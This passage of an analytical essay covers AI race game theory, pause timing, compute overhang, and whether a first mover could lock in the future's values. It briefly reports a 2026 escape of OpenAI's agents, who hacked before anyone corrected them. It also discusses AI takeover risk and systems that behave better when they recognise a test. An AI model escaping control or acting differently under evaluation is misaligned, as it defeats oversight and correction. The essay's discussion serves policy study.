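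The same two countries can be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think a hurried AI would be. Suppose each values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. If both hold back until AI is safe, each is equally likely to build it first, so restraint is worth 0.7 to each. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, and the risk of disaster is ten percentage points higher than if one races alone.

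| What happens | Value when a lone racer's risk is 10% | Value when it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| I race, my rival holds back | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both race | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| I hold back, my rival races | 0.36 | 0.24 |

With a 10 percent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whether the rival holds back (0.90 against 0.70) or races (0.56 against 0.36). With a 40 percent risk, it is a stag hunt, and a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because 0.70 beats 0.60. The game changes at a risk of 30 percent, which is half the enmity of 0.6. If the rival's victory were worth 0.8, it would change at 10 percent.

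Katja Grace argued in a 2023 *Time* essay, "AI Is Not an Arms Race", that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Even the leading country can therefore lose by rushing.

Researchers' choice of model partly reflects which risks they include. Abraham, Kavner and Moon frame the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

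Changing what the winner gets can also help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies rush to deploy AI even though they expect to lose on average, because waiting would leave them with almost nothing. The region disappears if the winner has to share enough of its profits.

In a stag hunt, whether a country should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. With the 40 percent risk in the table, it should hold back if it is more than about 52 percent confident that its rival will too. If a lone racer's risk is 60 percent and the risk in a mutual race is 70 percent, about 14 percent confidence is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections under an agreement can work even if they are far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice,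 so an agreement needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

### When racing is still the best reply

The best reply for those who favour racing is that their rivals will race whatever they do. Even Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state focused on survival would go ahead. In this case, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control. The United States therefore builds, because it sees that as the lower risk.

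More generally, racing is better when r < y × h. Here r is the risk from one's own AI, y is the probability that the rival builds AI if one holds back, and h is the share of the future's value lost if the rival does. In the example, y is 0.2 and h is 1.

A longtermist would usually make h smaller, because a future led by a rival may still contain most of what matters. Suppose the rival's AI has a 30 percent chance of escaping control, and that if it doesn't escape, the future is worth 80 percent as much as one led by one's own side. Then h is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. The acceptable risk falls from 20 percent to 8.8 percent, so the American project's 10 percent risk is now too high. But if the rival is certain to build superintelligence, y rises to 1 and the acceptable risk is 44 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the rival would go ahead and how bad it would be if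 it did.

The risk r also has to include the effect of the race itself. In the first column of the table, racing against a rival that is also racing is worthwhile because the second entrant raises the risk only from 10 to 20 percent. If the second entrant raised the risk above about 49 percent, holding back would be better even against a rival that never stopped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful answer with a model in which a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally capable states competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about the technology. A race is then the only stable outcome if a catastrophe is less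 than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, with both compared to losing without a catastrophe. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above that, each state does better to pause whatever the other does.

Someone who thinks extinction would be thousands of times worse than losing to a rival is far above the upper threshold. But the result depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". A state that pauses in this model keeps working with maximum safety, and at parity it still has about an 18 percent chance of beating a racing rival. Without that chance, pausing would only let the rival win at the same 15 percent risk, and racing would always be the better reply. Pausing against a determined racer is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the world safer in some way, such as by slowing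 the rival, sharing safety research or reducing the pressure on the rival to hurry.

Similarly, racing helps only if the winner uses its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the case for racing assumes the American government would make safety a priority, and they see little sign of that under President Trump.

### How the race story spread in Washington

If the game is a stag hunt, persuading Americans that China is racing can start a race even if China was not racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American story of an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report it cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official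 later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

Under President Biden, the idea of an AI race helped to justify limits on chip exports. Officials increasingly thought that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it a lasting advantage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US try to build AGI first, through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

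The story was also used to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website saying that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, using it to support requests ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses connected American values with unrestricted AI development and that several senators then repeated the connection.

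China's published plans don't fit well with the idea that it is racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that its main national AI strategy, AI+, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an assessment that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

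There is evidence on the other side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an April 2025 meeting at which President Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A secret project would not appear in public documents, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Still, wanting strong AI industries and better chips is different from trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else, whatever the consequences.

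The story of a race can affect Chinese decisions too. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. A review of research on the "AI cold war" by He and Heeks reports a similar criticism, that such language intensifies military competition on both sides.

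In the stag hunt with a 40 percent risk, a government should hold back if it is 60 percent confident that its rival will too, and race if it is only 40 percent confident. Better information about China could therefore change the right decision even if the technology stayed the same. If leaders put the risk at 10 percent, as in the first column, reassurance about China would not be enough, because they would still expect to gain by racing against a rival that had stopped.

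## Whether a pause makes the later arrival of AI more abrupt

Even if every developer stopped at the same moment, so that nobody lost the lead, a pause could raise the risk by making AI arrive more suddenly afterwards. The usual explanation is overhang, the build-up of unused computing power or knowledge during the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines the size of an overhang as the number of factors of ten by which leading labs could quickly enlarge their training runs if they wanted to and were free to.

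### How an overhang builds up

The capability of an AI system depends largely on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute grows as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and companies spend more. Suppose that each year cheaper chips multiply it by 1.3, better algorithms by 2 and higher spending by 2.3, so that it grows about sixfold. The figure for chips is close to the historical trend, and the other two are invented.

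If governments now halted all large training runs for two years, the size of the jump in AI capabilities when they resumed would depend on what continued during the pause.

| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective compute | Ordinary progress this equals | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 24 months |
| Cheaper chips | 1.7 times | 3.5 months | 20.5 months |
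| Cheaper chips and better algorithms | 6.8 times | 13 months | 11 months |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 36 times | 24 months | None |

If all three continue, the pause does not delay AI. When it ends, companies go straight to the models they would have had by then anyway, without the intermediate ones they could have learned from.

If only chips and algorithms improve during the pause, companies jump when it ends to the level they would otherwise have reached after 13 months. Safety researchers have had 24 months to prepare instead of 13, but only older models to study. They are still better prepared than without a pause if a month's work on those models is worth more than about 53 percent of a month's work on steadily improving ones. If only chips improve, 15 percent is enough. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from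 the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it seems. In this example, the stronger claim holds only if everything driving AI progress keeps growing or safety research during the pause is very unproductive.

The effect depends heavily on how fast chips improve during the pause. A commenter on the same post imagined a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips each quadrupled the computing power that the same money could buy, for a total gain of 64 times. If computing power for the same money instead doubled every two and a half years, the gain over three years would be about 2.3 times.

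Spending also can't jump overnight. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Its examples of data centres larger than a gigawatt take two to five years, and it considers the low end more typical. If construction stops along with training, the overhang stays small. But companies might keep building data centres to serve customers, and could switch the chips to training on the day the pause ended.

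### Belrose's argument about feedback

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, explains why a jump in AI capability would be dangerous. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so developers have to observe how an AI behaves and correct its faults. When each model is only modestly stronger than the last, they can do this while the faults are still minor, and use well-tested models to help align the next one. After a large jump they have less time, and the new model may be too capable for them to correct. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps.

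A pause would weaken this feedback in two ways. While it lasted, researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. Belrose compares this with the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on and produced mostly theory. Belrose thinks that work did little good and perhaps some harm. When the pause ended, the overhang would cause a jump. The price-performance of chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but the computing power that companies could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause. Belrose also expects that politics would make the pause end hastily.

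The argument depended on the assumption that researchers could learn little more from GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, because it was already well aligned. Events since then support the claim that researchers learn more from stronger models, since they could not have studied the 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents in a model too weak to attempt it. But the agents did their hacking before anyone corrected them, so Belrose seems to have been too confident about learning from mistakes.

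Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause, because each increase in computing power would improve AI less than the one before. That assumption is weaker now that AI helps develop its successors. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI could arrive abruptly even if nobody pauses. Automation might also enlarge the jump after a pause if AI researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause.

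Finally, Belrose expected a realistic pause to leave out hardware, as most proposals did in 2023. A pause could also cover hardware, as the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would, and that ban would be closer to the row of the table in which nothing continues. Hardware is harder to restrict because consumer electronics and science also use the chips, and Belrose fears that a global body strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. Leaving hardware out makes a pause easier to enforce at first but more dangerous to end.

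### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhang were common, it should appear in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for it in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The search looked for steady growth interrupted by an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend because inputs had improved during the pause. It also covered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

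The AI Impacts study found no clear case. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which made no significant progress until 1963. The study attributes the pause to the Second World War, which shifted industry to more urgent work. More powerful engines then helped the record rise very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

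This is evidence against assuming that a paused technology will catch up completely, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog pointed out that many technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Long pauses in important technologies are also rare, so there were few good comparisons for the search to find.

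### Saving a pause for later

The overhang argument is about what happens after a pause, but a separate argument is that an early pause wastes an opportunity. The researcher Carl Shulman explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, why he hadn't signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, although he supported a later statement that AI posed a risk of extinction.

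Shulman expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. Around the same time, AI may become able to threaten a takeover or undermine nuclear deterrence. Extra time would be most valuable then, because six more months would quadruple a critical period of two months but lengthen five years of ordinary progress by only a tenth. Clear evidence of danger would also make it easier to win political support for a pause. If only the most worried companies paused earlier, they would lose influence to the least worried and might be unable to pause when it mattered more.

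The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added a political version of the argument, and Shulman agreed with it. Any given level of public concern supports only a limited amount of burdensome policy, and a six-month halt would infuriate people who want AI soon while adding little safety. Shulman would rather ask governments to support alignment research and learn to supervise AI companies.

Shulman thinks the best outcome might be an international deal that controls the pace during the dangerous period, so the argument isn't a case for racing. The next best would be a race between large blocs in which the leader could spend six or twelve months on safety. The worst would be a close race among companies. Shulman was also more favourable to a binding agreement among all the great powers than to a voluntary pause.

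By these standards, the case for slowing down is stronger in 2026 than in 2023. AI already does part of the research that produces better AI, OpenAI's agents have publicly shown one kind of danger, and the heads of the largest labs have endorsed a slower pace. Someone who opposed the 2023 letter for Shulman's reasons could support a slowdown now.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is technically possible, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He bases this advice on models that weigh safety progress against the deaths that occur while people wait.

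In the simplest model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before superintelligence and at a rate m₁ of about 0.07 percent a year after a successful launch. Safety research lowers the risk of a fatal launch at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is when that risk reaches (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months.

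The longtermist example in the opening section used the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, and its best delay was about 22 years. The results differ because Bostrom's paper counts only people now alive. During a delay, 2.5 percent of them die each year, whereas the longtermist example set the yearly chance of losing the whole future at 0.2 percent. Bostrom had planned to analyse the long-run question too, but set it aside for later work that "might never get done".

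In a more detailed model, the rate of safety progress varies. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so the risk falls fast at first and then more slowly. In one scenario, a starting risk of 20 percent would fall as follows.

| Time after AGI becomes available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
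|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Still falling slowly |

Bostrom calculates that the pause should last 1.3 years in this scenario, just long enough to get the fast safety gains. The best length is the same for a starting risk of 50 percent, in which case AGI would still have a 26 percent chance of killing everyone at launch. If AGI is five years away and people can speed it up, the best plan for a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

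Under the same schedule, the best timing is different when the whole future counts. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the pause should last 6.3 years if the background danger is 0.2 percent a year, and about 33 years if it is 0.1 percent. There is also less reason to hurry toward AGI. If safety research before AGI lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, one more year of it reduces the final risk from 8.1 to 7.7 percent. This improves the odds of success by about 0.4 percent, twice the 0.2 percent lost to background danger.

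So the advice to go slowly once AGI is reached carries over to longtermism better than the advice to reach AGI quickly. Moving quickly before AGI makes more sense if the total amount of delay is limited, as Shulman thinks, because a year of delay used early is then unavailable later, when it would do more good.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out too much even about people alive today, many of whom care about future generations and few of whom would accept a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living a thousand years. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom doesn't discuss. Bostrom does say that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

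### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, including overhang. In an extreme case of overhang, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware that nobody can control. In several others, work continues despite the pause because it moves underground or to less careful countries, military projects are exempt, or signatories to a treaty cheat. Badly written rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. A pause might also cause a recession, prolong exposure to risks that better AI could reduce, require a powerful system of control, or never end.

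The remaining failures are political. An early pause may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. If warnings are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. A campaign for a pause could also intensify international competition, push some supporters towards extremism, or lead the industry to unite against safety researchers.

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail doesn't show that speed is safer. He gives no probabilities, and a comparison would also need a list of what can go wrong at full speed. Some of the failures, such as useless rules, might leave the danger roughly unchanged. Others are unlikely to occur together, since a pause that many developers evade is unlikely to prevent advanced AI permanently. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, including more money for safety research.

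The risks depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. Government moratoria and international bans can last longer, and they carry more risk of militarisation or of becoming permanent.

An early pause might make people more willing to pause again, whereas the worry about pausing too early assumes that it would use up their willingness. During a short early pause, governments would have to learn to inspect data centres, count chips and settle who can order a restart, and that practice would make a later pause easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one of the models in the previous section, also suggests that restraint is easier to establish early. There has not yet been a large pause in AI that could test either view.

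### Recognising the right moment

A plan to pause late works only if someone can tell when it is time to pause. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test the system repeatedly and launch or wait depending on the results. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year before then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. But the tests in the model usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Tests also help only if decision-makers act on the results, and a system that recognised that it was being tested might behave better than usual.

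The dangerous period may also be short. If AI research speeds up as much as Shulman expects, a government that waits for clear evidence may have only weeks to negotiate, just when every developer has the most to gain by continuing. Governments will usually have some reason to wait longer, because next year's models will be stronger and the evidence clearer.

Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which test results or incidents would trigger a pause. This would work only if they kept the agreement, and Anthropic's abandoned commitments to pause are a reason to doubt that they would.

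## Whether the first to reach advanced AI could fix the future's values

A country or company that builds advanced AI first might keep control of it and use its lead to reshape the world. This would matter a great deal to people living at the time, but it would matter to the long-run future only if the effects lasted. A power that led for fifty years and then faded might leave the next million years much as they would have been anyway. The argument for building advanced AI first therefore requires both that the lead become dominance and that the dominance last.

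A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring such a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that it would in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series.

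### From a lead to dominance

A leader would pull ahead fastest through AI research that speeds itself up. If it is three months ahead when its AI starts doing research at ten times the human pace, it will have made 30 months of ordinary progress by the time its rival reaches the same point. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that growth of this kind could soon make even a small lead decisive.

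However, the gap is still three months in calendar time. If progress levels off, the rival catches up three months later, so the leader has to turn better software into lasting power before then. Governments are slow at this. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that testing a technology and rewriting military doctrine usually take much longer than the breakthrough itself.

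A country could become dominant through economic growth, without a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson assumes that AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, so bigger economies grow faster. An economy that starts with output Y₀ then produces Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant. In this model, output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), although real growth would reach physical limits first.

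In one example, two blocs that do not trade with each other start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. The larger bloc's share rises to 67 percent when it is halfway to the date when its output would become infinite, 86 percent when it is 90 percent of the way there, and 98 percent when it is 99 percent of the way. If both blocs grew at the same constant rate, the larger bloc's share would stay at 60 percent.

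A country with less than half of world output can't do this alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Davidson estimates that a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would increase its share to about 70 percent, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Davidson finds one objection most convincing, that rivals could copy the leader's work, which already helps Chinese developers keep up. OpenAI, for example, made its o1 model much easier to reproduce by announcing it with a graph of how it performed. Companies would also earn the most from AI by using it to direct workers and factories, which are mostly in other countries, so those countries would end up making the new robots. To prevent this, the leading government would have to block many of its own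 companies' most profitable sales. A LessWrong commenter on the essay replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. That might protect discoveries, but rivals could still take apart robots sold abroad and copy them.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. A group that had seized power in a coup might be more willing to do this than a democracy, which would have to make its own citizens and allies poorer. Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to succeed. If it had $1 trillion of machinery and a nine-month lead, its machinery would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world.

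A country seeking military dominance through AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani argue that a country able to answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike can still refuse demands that threaten its survival, however far behind it is in AI. To remove that ability, an attacker would have to destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down its missiles. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten, and it could not rehearse the attack on the real targets.

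Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that such attacks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker and can't keep up. If automated engineering cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the leader can outbuild its rival. Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could make this realistic by the mid-2030s, along with satellites and underwater drones that track submarines.

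Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that space-based interceptors would number from several thousand to tens of thousands and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars upfront. They also think Russia and China could easily counter the interceptors. A tenfold fall in price would remove the objection about cost, but Russia and China might still be able to counter the system easily.

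Fear of the attacks that Katzke and Futerman describe might also restrain the leader. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI supremacy. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only early, since a leader far enough ahead will already have trained the AI it needs.

### Resources in space

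Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that captured even 1 percent of the sun's output would have over ten million times as much energy as the whole planet receives. Davidson points out that claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90 percent of world output might lose its lead once technology stopped improving and others caught up. But if it first claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology.

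The United States is well placed to try. SpaceX launches nearly 80 percent of all payload sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). The notes to a Forethought podcast (2026) say the company's Starship rocket could give the country around 99 percent of launch capacity. They also discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, and how they might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack, a guest on the podcast, expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

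It is unclear whether a country could claim much more than its share of the world economy. If several countries expanded together, each might keep roughly the share it started with. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that whoever first began a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun, would probably gain a decisive advantage, unless AI had already given someone one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests treaties or norms that would delay large claims in space. Such an agreement would make arriving first less valuable without slowing AI.

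### The atomic monopoly of 1945–49

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not use them against the Soviet Union or turn the monopoly into lasting control. In 1946 it proposed an international authority over atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States and its allies responded with an airlift.

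Part of the explanation is that America had few bombs, only about nine in mid-1946. Winter-Levy says American leaders also held back because they doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than US intelligence expected. It had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies had given the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed it. Weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the Soviet test. But some senior officials did not believe the news until they saw further intelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

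The philosopher Bertrand Russell had expected the bomb to force a more drastic outcome. In the late 1940s he urged the West to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic weapons, under threat of war if necessary. In a 1950 essay, "The Future of Mankind", he predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would be extinct, would have fallen back into barbarism, or would live under a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. Instead, several armed powers coexisted for the rest of the century. Luck may have played a part, so the failure of the forecast doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

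This history is a reason not to assume that a leader will use or keep its advantage, but it is weaker evidence about whether a leader in AI could. An atomic bomb did not help its owner design the next one, as advanced AI might. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that military technology used to advance slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, and AI could end that. A breakthrough in AI may also leave no trace like the radioactive dust of 1949, so rivals might not know that they had to respond. Scruples about a surprise attack would not stop a country that gained dominance by growing faster or by settling space.

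### How dominance could last

Past regimes have ended when rulers died, their successors wanted something else, soldiers disobeyed or outsiders invaded. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how advanced AI could remove these causes. They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. A locked-in society may therefore keep changing, as long as only a narrow range of outcomes remains likely.

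Their first mechanism is error-free digital storage. A regime could copy files exactly and use intact copies to repair damaged ones. If it keeps ten copies, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of damage in a year, the chance that all ten are damaged in the same year is one in 10^20. The copies would also have to survive dangers that threaten all of them at once, such as a war or a shared software flaw.

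The regime would store an AI that understood its constitution as the makers did, because later readers may interpret the written text differently. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what they had meant.

The second mechanism is enforcement by AI systems that do not age or change sides. They could run the police and the army, and the regime could regularly reload the original AI to check whether the working copies' goals had drifted. The third is the absence of outside rivals, either because one power rules the world or because attack has become much harder than defence. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution with all three could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps for trillions.

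MacAskill adds ways that people themselves could preserve their values. Rulers might live indefinitely, choose the next generation's preferences, or edit their own minds so their views could never change. Once there are no major technologies left to discover, new inventions will no longer upset the existing order. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. That would be an enormous effect, but most of the variance would still depend on later generations.

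### Doubts about permanence

All the AI mechanisms for fixing the future's values depend on alignment. Preserving a regime's goals for a million years would require far more reliable AI than providing a useful assistant does, and a developer that hurries has less time to make its AI reliable. If the AI systems enforcing those goals are slightly misaligned, the regime may lock in values that nobody chose.

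Permanence also requires the regime's risk of collapse to keep falling. With a constant 0.1 percent chance of collapse each year, a regime lasts 1,000 years on average and almost certainly ends within 10,000. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of collapse of about 0.7 in a million.

MacAskill's answer is what he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Its chance of lasting depends on how the risk of failure changes from stage to stage, which nobody knows. If the risk stays at 5 percent per stage, the government has about a 42 percent chance of getting through the 17 stages needed to reach a million years. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves at every stage, the government has about a 90 percent chance of lasting indefinitely.

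Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed lock-in as a weak point in his case that this may be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that the discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. The 2022 paper supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument is about what is feasible, and no institution has yet tested it.

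The economist Robin Hanson raises a different doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. This limit matters if most of the future's value lies beyond it. But a billion years is as long as Greaves and MacAskill assumed in their estimate of future population, and is long enough for almost any longtermist argument.

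If several powers had advanced AI and defence were much easier than attack, each could keep its territory and fix its own values at home. Being first would then affect the size of a country's share, but it would not let that country decide for everyone. It also might not stop a rival dictatorship from becoming permanent within its own borders. The powers could also bind themselves to a treaty by building AI systems to enforce it, if each could inspect the others' systems.

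### A ruler, a set of values or an open process

The argument for speed treats one kind of lock-in as a prize and two others as disasters.

A person or small group is locked in as ruler when they can hold power indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his mind. People who become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel, and they don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

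Values can become fixed without a dictator. If parents and companies could choose the beliefs of every new person and AI, they might choose whatever their society already approved of. The result could be peaceful and popular but preserve a serious moral mistake, just as a society that had locked in its values a few centuries ago might have preserved slavery.

An open process fixes only the conditions under which people can go on arguing, learning and correcting mistakes. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses the word "viatopia" for a society able to guide itself towards the best outcomes without knowing yet what they are. Such a society would have little existential risk, many moral views and careful ways of making big decisions. Someone who wants good actors to reach advanced AI first usually hopes they would use their lead to set this up. (Which countries would be likeliest to do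 so is the subject of the next section.)

The categories overlap, because an open process needs some permanent protection against people who would close it. Its founders have to decide which rules can never be changed, and they may decide badly. One remedy in *How to Make the Future Better* is to give major laws and institutions an expiry date, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network, started under interim agreements, whose temporary nature helped persuade other countries to take part alongside the United States.

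MacAskill warns that even a democracy could become autocratic after gaining world dominance, because its government would no longer need its citizens as workers or soldiers.

### What being first is worth

Suppose that a future in which a bad rival locks in its values is worth half as much as any other future, and that the rival is no more likely than anyone else to lose control of its AI. If the rival comes first, the expected loss is 0.5 × d × p, where d is the chance that its lead becomes dominance and p is the chance that this dominance is permanent. The table shows the largest extra risk of existential catastrophe worth accepting to guarantee reaching advanced AI first.

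| d | p | Chance of permanent dominance | Acceptable risk if the rival would otherwise win | Acceptable risk if the rival would otherwise have a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 32% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The chances of dominance and permanence are probably correlated, since technology that can defeat every rival may also help suppress them afterward. So p has to be the chance of permanence given dominance, which may be higher than the chance of permanence for a typical regime.

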